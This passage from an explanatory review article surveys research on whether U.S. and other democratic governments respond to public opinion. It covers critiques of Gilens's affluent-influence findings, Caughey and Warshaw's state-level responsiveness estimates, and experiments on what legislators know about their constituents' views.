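| Median-income and affluent | Median-income | (−0.01) | 0.66 | (0.25) |
| | Affluent | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Poor and affluent | Poor | (0.02) | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| | Affluent | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

For the poor, both methods give a clear positive slope where Gilens found none. For median-income citizens, the evidence is less consistent. Matching leaves only 166 proposals and gives an estimate of 0.66, with a 95 percent range of 0.30 to 1.06. Using separate intercepts gives an estimate of 0.25, with a range of −0.08 to 0.59, which includes zero.

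Enns also created artificial data in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence, with a coefficient of 0.164 each, and in which proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did had the higher intercept seen in the real data. Gilens's method gave coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as his published results. The method can therefore show no influence for the poor even when they have as much influence as the affluent.

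The same selection produces surprising results for other groups. Two earlier studies of Gilens's data kept only the proposals on which men and women differed. One found almost no relationship between women's preferences and policy, and the other found a negative one. When Enns compared Republicans with independents and Democrats in this way, independents and Democrats appeared to have no influence. He finds it hard to believe that the government ignored more than half the electorate in each case. With separate intercepts, the estimates for all three groups become positive and significant.

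### Why removing the paradox does not settle the question

Enns says explicitly that these corrected slopes do not show that ordinary citizens have influence. He created another set of artificial data in which officials ignored the poor. After matching, the poor still had a coefficient of 0.31, because their opinions are so similar to those of the affluent, who did have influence. When he made officials ignore the affluent, the affluent also had a coefficient of 0.31.

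The four invented policies show why no method can extract the answer from such data. At least three different governments would produce exactly the same table:

- One listens only to the affluent. The share adopted is always half of affluent support plus 5 points.
- One gives both groups equal weight, so that 20 more points of support in either group add 5 points of adoption. For some other reason, such as lobbying, proposals that the affluent like more have a head start of 10 points.
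- One listens only to median-income citizens, but the head start is 20 points.

A researcher can choose between these only by finding out where the head start comes from. Gilens's conclusion requires the first government. His critics have shown that the other two are also possible, but not that either is more likely.

Enns therefore recommends using the data to study the public as a whole. In a logistic regression with public support and interest-group positions, each scaled from 0 to 1, the coefficients are 2.95 for the public and 2.66 for interest groups. When he separates the groups by type, the coefficient is 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The public's coefficient is good evidence that policy follows public opinion on average, holding interest-group positions constant. But average public support correlates at 0.99 with support among median-income respondents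 and at 0.95 with support among affluent ones, so the public's coefficient would look much the same if officials responded only to the affluent.

### What the head start means

The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the new article with Enns in May 2026. In a blog post, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires ..."?* (2026), he accepts the methodological point but doubts that it changes the political conclusion very much. Enns himself finds that proposals are more likely to become law when the affluent like them more than other people do. Gelman thinks this sounds close to what most readers had already taken from Gilens. He also suspects that people always understood headlines about politicians listening to the rich as relative claims.

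Enns replies that much of the coverage took the claim of no influence literally, and that this matters because ordinary people can do nothing if officials have always ignored most voters, whereas more political engagement might have more effect if officials respond to the public. He also doubts that the head start is an advantage for the affluent. He compares two proposals that only 17 percent of the affluent supported, a cut in Medicare spending in 1986 and an increase in the defense budget in 1989. The poor liked the Medicare cut even less (6 percent) and the defense increase more (30 percent). The cut therefore belongs to the set with the better chance of adoption, but about 83 percent of the affluent opposed it, so it is odd to describe its adoption as the affluent getting their way.

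His other argument, that officials could not respond to the gap between income groups because they lack such detailed data, is less convincing. The first of the three imaginary governments follows the affluent without knowing about any gap, yet a researcher who plots its decisions against median-income support will find a higher intercept.

The Medicare example points to a problem for the theory that officials listen only to the affluent. If they did, two proposals equally popular with the affluent would be equally likely to be adopted, whatever the poor thought. But among proposals with the same affluent support, those that the affluent liked more than the poor did had about twice the odds of adoption. When the affluent are compared with median-income citizens instead, the difference is smaller and could be due to chance.

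Something besides the opinions of the affluent therefore seems to help these proposals. Erikson suggested in 2015 that policies favored by lower-income people may face a more difficult political environment, even if politicians do not deliberately ignore those people. Interest groups or politicians' own beliefs could be responsible. So could the very rich, if their opinions differ from those of the poor in the same direction as the opinions of the affluent do, but by more.

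Gelman gives another example from his earlier research on voting in American states. The difference between Republican and Democratic states matched the views of upper-income voters much more closely than those of lower-income voters. Anyone comparing states would therefore have found that politicians' positions followed upper-income opinion, even if no politician paid special attention to it.

### Evidence from other data and other countries

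Since Gilens's data cannot settle the dispute, studies that use other data deserve more weight than they have received. Enns reviews several on American legislators. The political scientist Larry Bartels found that senators responded unequally to different income groups, but could not rule out that House members responded equally. Yosef Bhatti and Erikson repeated the Senate analysis with two much larger samples and did not find the inequality.

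Brunner, Ross and Washington studied California using referendum votes instead of surveys. They compared legislators' votes on 77 issues with how residents of the poorest and wealthiest neighborhoods voted on the same proposals, and did not find that people with lower incomes were less well represented. Referendum votes are a more reliable measure of what people want than survey answers. But the study covers only legislators' votes, and a legislature can represent the poor in those votes while bills that would help them never reach the floor.

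Ruben Mathisen in Norway and Wouter Schakel in the Netherlands followed Gilens's approach and also found that policy was much more responsive to the affluent than to people on lower incomes. Similar findings in countries with less economic inequality and different political institutions would normally strengthen Gilens's case, but according to Enns, Mathisen and Schakel also selected proposals with preference gaps. They may have found a real inequality that many democracies share, or the same statistical problem may have affected all of the results.

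Other researchers, including Mathisen and several co-authors in 2023, used the gap between affluent support and another group's support to predict whether a proposal passes. Enns points out that this method assumes the two groups have equal and opposite influence. If A is affluent support and M is the other group's, the regression contains the term b(A − M), which equals bA − bM, so a positive coefficient for the affluent requires an equal negative one for the other group. In Gilens's data, for example, comparing the affluent with the poor gives 2.70 for the affluent and therefore −2.70 for the poor. A positive b still shows that proposals are more likely to pass when affluent support is higher relative to the other group's, but it cannot show that policy ignores the other group.

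Not all of this research finds that the affluent prevail. Enns lists studies in which the result depended on the policy, the region or the party in power. In these studies, policy sometimes matched the preferences of middle-income or even the lowest-income people more closely. One is a 2020 article by Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen. A commenter on Gelman's post suggests Switzerland as a better place to test the question, since voters there can overturn laws parliament has passed. If lower-income voters were more likely to vote against those laws, that would be evidence that parliament had been closer to what the wealthy wanted.

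### The missing data on the very rich

Gilens's data don't measure the opinions of the very rich, whom many readers had in mind when they saw his results. In 2022 a household at the 90th income percentile earned about $155,000. Enns calculates that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn that much. He agrees with Gelman that political influence probably increases a great deal between that income and the top of the distribution, but a study of the 90th percentile cannot show this increase.

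Page and Gilens suspect that the truly wealthy hold much of the influence. Their results would fit this suspicion if affluent opinion were a good guide to the opinions of the very rich. To test this, Enns uses a survey of wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million. Across 66 policy questions, the correlation between the respondents' opinions and the general public's was 0.67.

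If the policy preferences of median-income citizens correlate at 0.94 with those of the affluent but at only 0.67 with those of the very rich, then the preferences of the affluent and the very rich can correlate with each other at no more than about 0.88. The affluent would then resemble the middle class more than they resemble the very rich, and Enns concludes that the affluent cannot stand in for multimillionaires.

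This argument uses the raw correlation of 0.94. With Gilens's corrected figure of 0.78, the limit rises to 0.99, and the opinions of the affluent could closely match those of the very rich. So even this question depends partly on the disputed correction. The Chicago survey cannot settle it directly, because it covers one metropolitan area at one time, while Gilens needed opinions on hundreds of proposals over two decades.

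## Caughey and Warshaw: slow change in the American states since 1936

Gilens had many cases but no changes in opinion, and Stimson and his colleagues had only about four large swings in opinion. The political scientists Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw avoided both limits by following the fifty American states over eight decades. They reported their results in the article *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (online 2017, print 2018) and extended them in the book *Dynamic Democracy* (2022). They find that state policy follows state opinion by a small amount each year, and that these yearly changes add up if the change in opinion lasts.

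### Fifty publics instead of one

In the early 1930s Idaho and Vermont had almost identical policies. Both taxed personal and corporate income, and neither had a sales tax or a minimum wage. They remained similar until the 1970s and then moved apart. Vermont adopted strict environmental standards and set its minimum wage above the national one, while Idaho capped property taxes and restricted access to abortion. An average of the two states could have stayed level throughout, but separate figures for each state let a researcher ask whether Vermont's public moved left relative to Idaho's before Vermont's policies did.

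States also share a president, a national economy and the federal constitution. If a recession changes opinion and policy everywhere in the same year, a researcher can subtract the change common to all the states and study what remains. A researcher with only a single national series can't do this, because identifying the common change requires comparing states.

The book's main analysis has more than 4,200 observations, each for one state in one year, but they amount to far fewer separate tests because a state's policies change little from year to year and national politics affects all the states at once. When Republicans gain seats in the U.S. House, they nearly always gain seats in state legislatures too. Caughey and Warshaw put the correlation between the two at 0.90.

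### Scoring states and their publics

Caughey and Warshaw (2016) combined data on 148 state policies into a yearly score of how liberal each state's policies were from 1936 to 2014. They did this with a latent-variable model, which uses many observable things to infer something they all depend on but nobody can observe directly, much as a teacher infers a pupil's ability from a test. A state's score depends much more on policies that liberal states adopt and conservative states don't than on policies that both adopt equally often.

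Opinion is harder to measure, because a national poll of 1,000 people includes only about two Vermonters. As Kriner (2024), in a review of *Dynamic Democracy*, describes, Caughey and Warshaw pooled the standard academic surveys with questions from hundreds of polls in the archive of the Roper Center. Their model makes up for thin samples partly by using the estimates for neighboring years. The book has separate scores for economic issues, such as taxes and welfare, and for cultural issues, such as abortion and gun control. (The article calls the second group social issues.)

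These scores have no natural unit, so Caughey and Warshaw express them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores vary across all states and years. A shift of one standard deviation is large enough to move a public from the middle of the distribution to a position more liberal than about five-sixths of the states and years in the data.

The method has two limitations. The opinion and policy scores are on different scales, so the slope again cannot show whether people get as much change as they want. Using neighboring years to estimate opinion can also blur the date of a sudden shift in opinion, which makes it harder to tell when policy began to follow.

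### What the equation compares

The main equation in the book is:

Policy this year = state constant + year constant + ρ₁ × policy last year + ρ₂ × policy two years ago + β × opinion last year + e

The state constant accounts for whatever is always true of a state. If Vermonters have always been more liberal than Idahoans and have always had more liberal laws, that difference does not affect β. The year constant accounts for whatever happened in every state at once. The two terms for past policy, ρ₁ and ρ₂, measure how much of a state's recent position carries over. β therefore measures whether a state's policy moves left, relative to its own recent past and to the other states, in the year after its public is more liberal than usual.

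β is 0.08 for both economic issues (standard error 0.02) and cultural issues (standard error 0.03). So if a state's public becomes one standard deviation more liberal, its policy becomes 0.08 standard deviations more liberal the next year.

The year constants rule out a shared national trend as an explanation, but they also mean that if all fifty publics moved left together and all fifty governments followed, none of that change would count as responsiveness. The estimates therefore describe how states respond when their own opinion moves relative to the rest of the country. The effect of a nationwide shift could be larger or smaller.

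Year constants also cannot remove trends that affect only some states. If national parties and activists pushed both voters' views and the laws further left in liberal states and further right in conservative ones, opinion and policy would move together within each state even if officials ignored the voters. Caughey and Warshaw check one version of this problem by giving the South its own year constants. The estimates for the other states are then 0.08 for economic issues and 0.10 for cultural ones, so a separate southern trend does not account for the result.

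Caughey and Warshaw found that state policy changed after a party took control of a state, but they found no change in voters' absolute policy preferences. This is some evidence against the possibility that policy also changes opinion.

### How a small yearly effect adds up

An example with invented numbers shows why the effect of one year can be misleading. A state's public moves one unit to the left and stays there. Each year this adds 0.02 to the change in policy, and 95 percent of the previous year's total carries over. Policy moves by 0.02 in the first year. In the second year, 0.019 of that remains and opinion adds another 0.02, for a total of 0.039. The total grows toward 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, where the 5 percent that fades each year equals the 0.02 that opinion adds. After four years policy has moved by only 0.074, about 19 percent of the eventual change.

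Caughey and Warshaw estimate that a permanent shift of one standard deviation in opinion eventually moves economic policy by 0.31 standard deviations and cultural policy by 0.24. Their coefficients for past policy are 0.42 and 0.34 for economic issues, and 0.36 and 0.29 for cultural ones. The table compares the speed these coefficients imply with the speed of the invented case.

| | Invented example | Economic policy | Cultural policy |
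|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the first year | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Eventual effect | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Share complete after 1 year | 5% | 24% | 35% |
| Share complete after 4 years | 19% | 55% | 71% |
| Share complete after 10 years | 40% | 85% | 95% |
| Share complete after 20 years | 64% | 98% | over 99% |

The states respond much faster than the government in the invented example, but a study that stopped after four years, as Gilens's did, would still miss nearly half of the response on economic issues. By these estimates, most of the response to a single shift in opinion comes within ten years. When a state's policies change over several decades, as Vermont's did, public opinion has probably kept shifting too.

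The eventual effects are much less certain than the yearly ones. The margin of error in β alone would allow an eventual effect anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.50 for economic policy, and from 0.06 to 0.40 for cultural policy. Persistence matters just as much. With a β of 0.08, the eventual economic effect is 0.33 if the two coefficients for past policy add up to 0.76 and 0.44 if they add up to 0.82. (Caughey and Warshaw's figure of 0.31 differs slightly from 0.33 because the published coefficients are rounded.)

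Earlier researchers mostly compared states at a single point in time and found a stronger relationship between opinion and policy. The best-known example is *Statehouse Democracy*, a 1993 book by Robert Erikson, Gerald Wright and John McIver, which used data from around 1980. When Caughey and Warshaw compare states this way in their own data, the slope is 0.52 for economic issues and 0.68 for cultural ones. They argue that yearly responses can accumulate into such differences between states. But the eventual effects they estimate are only about 60 percent of the economic slope and 35 percent of the cultural one. The rest may come from long-standing differences between states, such as religion or political culture.

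### Responsiveness since the 1930s

Caughey and Warshaw estimated the equation separately for three eras to see whether responsiveness had changed. The table gives their one-year effect for each era and the eventual effect that their coefficients imply.

| Era | Economic: one year | Economic: eventual | Cultural: one year | Cultural: eventual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936–64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
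| 1965–92 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 1993–2020 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Before 1965, a change in public opinion had essentially no effect on a state's economic policy. Since 1993 the effect has been clear, and the increase is statistically significant. On cultural issues, the one-year effect shows no trend, and the estimate for the latest era is not statistically different from zero. But cultural policies now persist longer once a state adopts them, so the same yearly response can produce a larger total change over time.

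The estimated economic effect since 1993 is larger than the whole-period estimate after one year (0.12 against 0.08) but smaller in the long run (0.23 against 0.31). This happens because each state gets a new constant in each era. Some slow change in a state's policy is then counted as a change in the constant, which lowers the estimated persistence. Both versions of the equation are reasonable, so it is hard to give one figure for the long-run response.

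In the article, which covers 1936 to 2014, Caughey and Warshaw report that responsiveness was stronger on social issues than on economic ones and had increased over time. But in the book, which adds data to 2020, they find the same one-year effect in both domains and a clear increase only on economic issues.

There are good political reasons to expect an increase. Until the 1960s, southern states kept nearly all their Black citizens from voting, and rural districts in every region had far more seats in the legislature than their populations justified. Between 1935 and 1964, the publics of Florida and Ohio had about the same economic views. Ohio's policies were about as liberal as its public, but Florida's were 1.3 standard deviations more conservative than Ohio's. Although these practices have ended, southern states still have more conservative economic policies than their publics' views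 would predict. Over the whole period, the one-year economic effect in the South is close to zero, although there are too few southern states for a precise estimate.

The increase may also come partly from the scores themselves. Caughey and Warshaw acknowledge that a single left-right scale now accounts for more of the variation in both opinions and laws than it did in earlier decades. In 1950 a state could have responded to its voters on roads or schools in ways that had little to do with liberalism, and the equation would not have measured that response.

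Institutional reforms do not seem to have made much difference. In the article, Caughey and Warshaw found no sign that direct democracy or campaign finance rules affect responsiveness. In the book, they tested eleven common reforms, and none reliably improved how well state policy represents the public, though many of the estimates are imprecise.

### Changing officials' minds or changing officials

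Opinion can affect state policy when voters replace officials or when sitting officials adjust to it, which Stimson and his colleagues called rational anticipation. To separate the two, Caughey and Warshaw added party control of the governorship and the two legislative chambers to the equation. The effect of opinion on policy barely changed. They conclude that at most a quarter of the effect comes through changes in party control.

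The reason is that a state's policy views are a poor predictor of when party control will change, even though Republican and Democratic governments adopt clearly different policies. Since 1993, opinion on cultural issues would have had to become about four standard deviations more conservative to give Republicans one more of the three institutions, and opinion on economic issues about eight. Party loyalty matters much more. An increase of two standard deviations in the share of people who call themselves Republicans would have been enough.

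Party control doesn't change when one legislator replaces another from the same party, so Caughey and Warshaw also compared years that follow an election with years that don't, when nearly all the same people are in office. Policy responded to public opinion about equally in both. This is good evidence that officials adapt, but it may overstate how much they do. Legislators elected in one November pass laws for the next two years, so some of the election's effect can show up in the second year.

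Officials have some reason to adapt. A Republican state legislator whose voting record is one standard deviation more conservative, roughly the distance from one wing of a party to the other, can expect to lose about 3 percentage points of the vote in a lower-house election and 5 in a senate election. Caughey and Warshaw also find that a party that narrowly wins a governorship or a legislative chamber tends to do worse at the next election, but this penalty is no larger for parties that changed policy a lot than for those that changed it little.

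Kriner thinks perhaps the book's greatest limitation is that it does not explain its findings at the level of individual voters. If voters punish a party regardless of what it did, its leaders gain nothing by holding back. In the Niskanen Center's *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public*, the political scientist Steven Rogers also presents evidence that voters know too little about their state legislators to hold them accountable. Officials may still adapt because they fear that an opponent will publicize an unpopular vote, or because they overestimate how closely people are watching. These studies offer little direct evidence for either possibility.

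Replacement may matter more now than the average for eight decades suggests. According to Kriner, party control has had twice as large an effect on economic policy since 1993 as in earlier eras. The correlation between a public's economic conservatism and Republican control of its government also rose, from 0.15 before 1965 to 0.71 after 1992. Caughey and Warshaw suspect that replacement has become more important, but think the change may be too recent for their equation to detect. If they are right, a state's policy will depend increasingly on which party wins, which in turn depends heavily on national politics.

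### Why responsive states still miss the majority

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). They checked whether each state had the policy most of its residents wanted on 39 issues in the early 2000s. States were more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it, but policy matched the majority view only about half the time, roughly as often as if it had been chosen at random.

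Both results can hold because changing the law usually takes more than a bare majority. Suppose support for a law in eight states is 45, 52, 56, 60, 64, 68, 72 and 76 percent, and a state passes the law only if two-thirds of its residents want it. The last three states pass it and the first does not, so policy matches the majority in only those four states. Public support alone still determines which states have the law, so the states are responsive but have poor congruence.

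Laws against discrimination show the same pattern. In 2019 a majority in every state supported a ban on housing discrimination against gay people, but only 23 states had one.

In their own comparison of policy with majority opinion, Caughey and Warshaw found a match 59 percent of the time. The rate rises from 40 percent when an issue first reaches the agenda to about 70 percent three decades later. Caughey and Warshaw attribute most of the mismatch to status quo bias.

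Pollsters often ask about policies that a majority wants to change and seldom about laws that nearly everyone accepts, which makes congruence look lower than it is. This choice of issues also somewhat exaggerates the later improvement, since an issue that starts with a mismatch can only stay the same or get better. In Page and Shapiro's study, pollsters' choice of issues made government look more responsive.

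Newer studies, including work by Gabor Simonovits and Julia Payson in 2023, measure preferences and policy on the same scale. Researchers could use such data to check whether states that respond to opinion also change policy enough to match it, which neither a liberalism score nor a count of majorities can show.

The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, shows how policy can lag behind public opinion and also depend on which party governs. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered states generous federal money to cover more people, and a majority in every state favored expansion. Nearly every state under Republican control refused at first. The number of states that had expanded the program rose from 26 at the end of 2014 to 38 at the end of 2021. Some Republican governments had reversed their position, and voters in five states, including Idaho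 and Utah, had adopted expansion by ballot initiative. In Wisconsin, support rose from 69 percent in 2010 to 82 percent in 2020, but the Republican legislature, whose district map favored its party, continued to block expansion.

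## Experiments that change what legislators know about opinion

All of these studies are observational, so officials may have shaped the opinion they seem to follow, or a third factor may have influenced both opinion and policy. Although researchers cannot randomly change what the public wants, they can randomly change what legislators know about it. This avoids both problems when measuring how that knowledge affects what legislators do.

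### The case that officials lead opinion

Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro (Page's co-author in 1983) argue in *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000) that politicians use polls mainly to find the words and arguments that will win people over to policies they have already chosen. If Jacobs and Shapiro are right, a president who polls constantly may be no more responsive than one who never polls.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz looks at the same problem from the voters' side. A voter who agrees with her candidate about Social Security may have picked him for that reason, or she may have picked him first and then adopted his view. Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people to see which came first. He found that people mostly adopted the positions of politicians they already supported. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue more broadly that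 people vote largely out of group and party loyalty and take many of their policy views from their party. If they are right, officials can learn little from elections about what people independently want.

There is also experimental evidence that officials can lead opinion. For *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler worked with state legislators who wrote to constituents they disagreed with on an issue. Some constituents received a letter stating the legislator's position and others received none. In a second study, some letters explained the position at length and others only briefly. The letters moved constituents significantly toward the legislator's position.

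These findings are a serious problem for anyone who treats public opinion as independent of the government it influences. But persuading individuals doesn't necessarily change overall public opinion, because in a national dispute the other party is persuading people too. If Democrats adopt their leaders' position and Republicans adopt the opposite one, many people will have followed a politician, but the overall percentage in favor, which the studies of responsiveness rely on, will barely change.

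Soroka and Wlezien use the timing of changes to test whether officials lead public opinion. If officials routinely talked the public into a policy before adopting it, preferences would shift shortly before policy did, so future policy changes would predict current changes in preferences. They find little evidence of this, and the public's thermostatic reaction to spending also counts against it.

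A weak relationship in the timing test is more informative than a strong one. It counts against systematic persuasion, although a moderate amount could easily go undetected in a series of 25 years or fewer. A strong relationship would have been ambiguous, because it would also appear if officials were only following the public. The test also can't rule out common causes, such as a foreign crisis that alarms voters and ministers at the same time.

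### What happened in New Mexico

*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson 2011) reports an experiment from the summer of 2008, when New Mexico's legislature met in a special session to consider the governor's spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals, sent a randomly selected half of the legislators the results for their own districts, and compared the votes of the two halves.

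Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with opinion in their districts. The effect came mainly from districts where support for the spending was relatively weak. Legislators there had apparently expected more support, and they became less willing to vote for the spending when they learned otherwise. Where support was strong, the results mostly confirmed what legislators already believed.

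Random selection addresses both rival explanations. The governor's speeches and the state of the economy could influence both halves of the legislature. Some legislators may have persuaded constituents beforehand, but those who received the survey results were no more likely to have done so than those who did not. Apart from chance differences between the halves, only the survey results can explain the gap in their votes.

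Butler and Nickerson changed what legislators knew about their constituents' preferences without changing the preferences. For opinion to affect policy directly, officials have to notice what people want, that knowledge has to affect how they vote, their votes have to produce a law, and agencies have to carry it out. The experiment isolates the effect of knowledge on votes. It is good evidence that some legislators care what their constituents think, which a correlation between opinion and policy can't establish.

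The experiment shows that, in one setting, legislators are more likely to vote yes when they perceive more public support. It does not estimate responsiveness (B), which also depends on how much public opinion changes legislators' perceptions and on how votes turn into laws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10-point rise in public support raises the support legislators perceive by 6 points, and that each perceived point raises the chance of a yes vote by 1 point. A 10-point rise in public support then raises the chance of a yes vote by 6 points.

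The size of the effect also depends on how badly informed legislators were beforehand. A survey can change a legislator's vote only if he has misjudged his district and is willing to follow it, so a legislature that already knew what the public wanted and always acted on it would show no effect. Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators want to be more responsive than they normally are. This reflects well on their motives, but it also means that more of them would have voted against their districts without the survey.

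The evidence comes from one session of a legislature with 112 members, so even a large effect is estimated imprecisely. The survey results were also imprecise, because they averaged about 153 respondents in each of New Mexico's 70 House districts. Random sampling error alone gives a margin of about 8 points either way, so a legislator who read that 52 percent of his district supported a proposal could not be sure that a majority did.

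The experiment would also understate the effect of the information if legislators shared it. Suppose the survey raises a legislator's chance of voting with his district from 50 to 70 percent, but he mentions the results to colleagues who did not receive them, and their chance rises to 60. Comparing the two groups then shows an effect of 10 points when the true effect is 20. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalyzed the New Mexico data and reported that this had happened, making the total effect about twice as large as Butler and Nickerson's estimate. His model was supposed to let information pass between legislators with similar ideologies, but he later found a coding error that made all legislators equally similar. Butler and Nickerson's original finding still stands, but Coppock (2016), in a correction also titled *Information Spillovers*, withdraws the claim of a larger effect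 because the corrected estimates are too uncertain to show that indirect exposure changed anyone's vote.

### How wrong officials are about opinion

The survey results could change votes in New Mexico because some legislators had misjudged their districts. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, measured how common such mistakes are. In 2012 and 2014 they collected 3,765 surveys in which state legislators and candidates estimated what share of their constituents held a given view on issues such as gun control and same-sex marriage. They compared these guesses with estimates from a large academic survey. The 2014 academic survey had 56,200 respondents but few in any one legislative district, so Broockman and Skovron used a statistical model to estimate opinion in each district.

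Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than the survey indicated. The overestimate was largest on gun control, at more than 20 percentage points. Republicans made larger errors than Democrats, even within the same district. In districts where most people favored same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average believed their constituents opposed it by three to one. Sitting legislators made these errors too, as did politicians in very competitive districts, who have the most reason to judge opinion correctly.

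Broockman and Skovron also found a strong correlation between actual opinion and politicians' perceptions of it. Politicians in more liberal districts knew that their districts were more liberal, but politicians in all kinds of districts thought their constituents were further to the right than they were. Suppose a legislator underestimates support for every liberal proposal by 20 points. If support rises from 60 to 70 percent, he sees it rise from 40 to 50. He has noticed the whole change, and his vote could respond to it, but he won't believe that a majority favors a proposal until its support passes 70 percent. A legislature full of such people could be quite responsive to opinion but have low congruence with it, rejecting many policies that most voters want.

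One possible reason is that politicians learn about opinion from the people who contact them. In 2008, 36 percent of Republicans and 26 percent of Democrats said they had contacted their member of Congress. The rates had been about equal in the 1980s, when politicians did not appear to have the same conservative bias. Republican citizens were also especially likely to contact Republican politicians, who misjudged opinion the most. If this explanation is right, a change in who writes to officials, or the use of AI to write the letters, could change what officials believe about public opinion even if opinion stays the same.

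This explanation fits the evidence from outside the United States less well. *Politicians believe voters to be more conservative than they really are*, Jotup's repost of a research team's own summary, reports that the team interviewed 866 politicians in four other democracies and also found a conservative bias there. *Beyond the mean* (Dias, Lucas and Sheffer, 2026) reviews this and other cross-national work, and notes that it has not supported the idea that conservatives' greater contact with politicians causes the bias. A bias that appears under such different institutions is unlikely to come from the way American conservatives organized in the 2000s.

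Politicians may instead project their own views onto the public. *Projection in Politicians’ Perceptions of Public Opinion* (Sevenans, Walgrave and colleagues, 2023) examines this possibility. Projection could explain why right-wing politicians make larger errors, but it can't by itself explain why left-wing politicians also think the public is more conservative than it is. In an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, Alex Furnas discusses research in which unelected elites overestimated how many people agreed with them, but their estimates had no overall conservative bias.

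*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compares seven surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites with matching surveys of the American public between 2004 and 2024. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Many of the people who carry out policy may therefore misjudge what the public wants, and no experiment on legislators' votes would detect this.

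### Whether the errors are as large as they look

Some of the apparent error may come from how researchers ask the question. Dias and colleagues ran an experiment in which 788 municipal politicians in Canada estimated where their average constituent stood on a left-right scale, and also drew how all their constituents were spread along it. The averages calculated from the drawings were much closer to the truth than the direct estimates, and overstated constituents' conservatism by half as much. Dias and colleagues think drawing makes politicians work harder at the answer and suits the way they think about constituents, as groups who want different things. Politicians also tended to start by placing constituents close to their own position, which suggests that people like themselves come to mind first. This adds to the conservative bias for politicians on the right and partly cancels it for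 those on the left.

According to Not Another Politics Podcast's *Do Politicians Really Have A Conservative Bias?* (2025), the political scientist Adam Zelizer raises a more basic objection, that politicians may have a "midpoint bias" rather than a bias to the right. Suppose politicians guess halfway between the true percentage and 50. When 80 percent of constituents take the liberal side of an issue, politicians guess 65 and seem to overestimate how conservative their constituents are. When 30 percent take it, politicians guess 40 and seem to overestimate how liberal they are. If researchers ask mostly about popular liberal proposals, they will mistake this tendency to guess too close to 50 for a conservative bias.

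Midpoint bias would reduce responsiveness more than a uniform conservative bias. A politician who overestimates conservative opinion by 20 points everywhere still sees the full size of a change in opinion. One whose guesses fall halfway between actual support and 50 percent sees a rise from 60 to 80 percent as a rise from 55 to 65. The strong correlation that Broockman and Skovron report is compatible with either bias, because guesses can rank districts correctly while understating the differences between them. But midpoint bias alone does not explain why Republicans and Democrats describe the same district differently.

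Zelizer has also pointed out that the surveys themselves contain errors. When a politician's guess differs from a poll, researchers usually count the whole difference as the politician's mistake. But if respondents approve of an appealing proposal that they would reject after hearing the arguments against it, the politician may have the better estimate of how they would vote. Random error in a district's figure should cancel out across hundreds of politicians, but question wording that favors the liberal answer would make all of them look biased in the same direction. The same problem affects experiments, since a legislator who distrusts a poll may have good reason to.

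### What happened when others offered the data

If officials are badly informed and want to follow opinion, giving them better data should improve representation. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, tested part of this idea on a much larger scale than the New Mexico experiment. In two field experiments, they invited 2,346 American legislators to view an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Despite considerable outreach, only 11 percent opened it in the first experiment and 2.3 percent in the second. Those who opened it were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions.

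The low uptake shows that most legislators will not look for such data even when a researcher has done the work for them. It also makes the experiments a weak test of how reading the data would affect legislators. If reading the dashboard cut a legislator's error by 10 points and 11 percent of those invited read it, the average error across everyone invited would fall by about 1 point. It is more troubling that the legislators who did open it did not improve, but they were few. Even at the higher rate of 11 percent, only about 260 of all 2,346 legislators would have opened it.

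Kalla and Porter suggest that officials may resist factual information. Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes had reported in 2016 that politicians discount the opinions of constituents who disagree with them. Legislators may also have looked at the dashboard and forgotten figures they had no immediate use for. In New Mexico, by contrast, the results concerned proposals that legislators were about to vote on, and seeing them did not require logging in to a website.

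The null result does not contradict the earlier finding, because Kalla and Porter measured legislators' beliefs while Butler and Nickerson measured their votes, but it does limit what one can infer from that finding. Legislators can respond to clear information about a pending vote, yet they may not use polling data simply because it exists. A government could measure public opinion very well and be no more responsive than one that does not.

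Other experiments have had more success. *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate*, a summary from the Midwest Political Science Association, describes Miguel Pereira's research, including a study of Swiss legislators. He used brief prompts to discourage them from judging opinion by whichever voters came most easily to mind, and their beliefs became more accurate. Pereira also argues that uneven contact with voters can produce unequal representation even when legislators are not trying to favor anyone. If officials usually meet affluent people, they may follow affluent opinion because they sincerely believe everyone shares it. That is one possible explanation for the pattern Gilens reported.

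Broockman and Skovron cite experiments by Daniel Bergan and a co-author in which a few dozen calls from constituents changed how legislators voted. These experiments support the idea that officials respond to what they hear, but a few dozen callers are not a representative sample of the district. If organized calls can change votes as a poll can, then how officials vote is strongly linked to what they believe, but a vocal minority can benefit from that link as easily as the majority.

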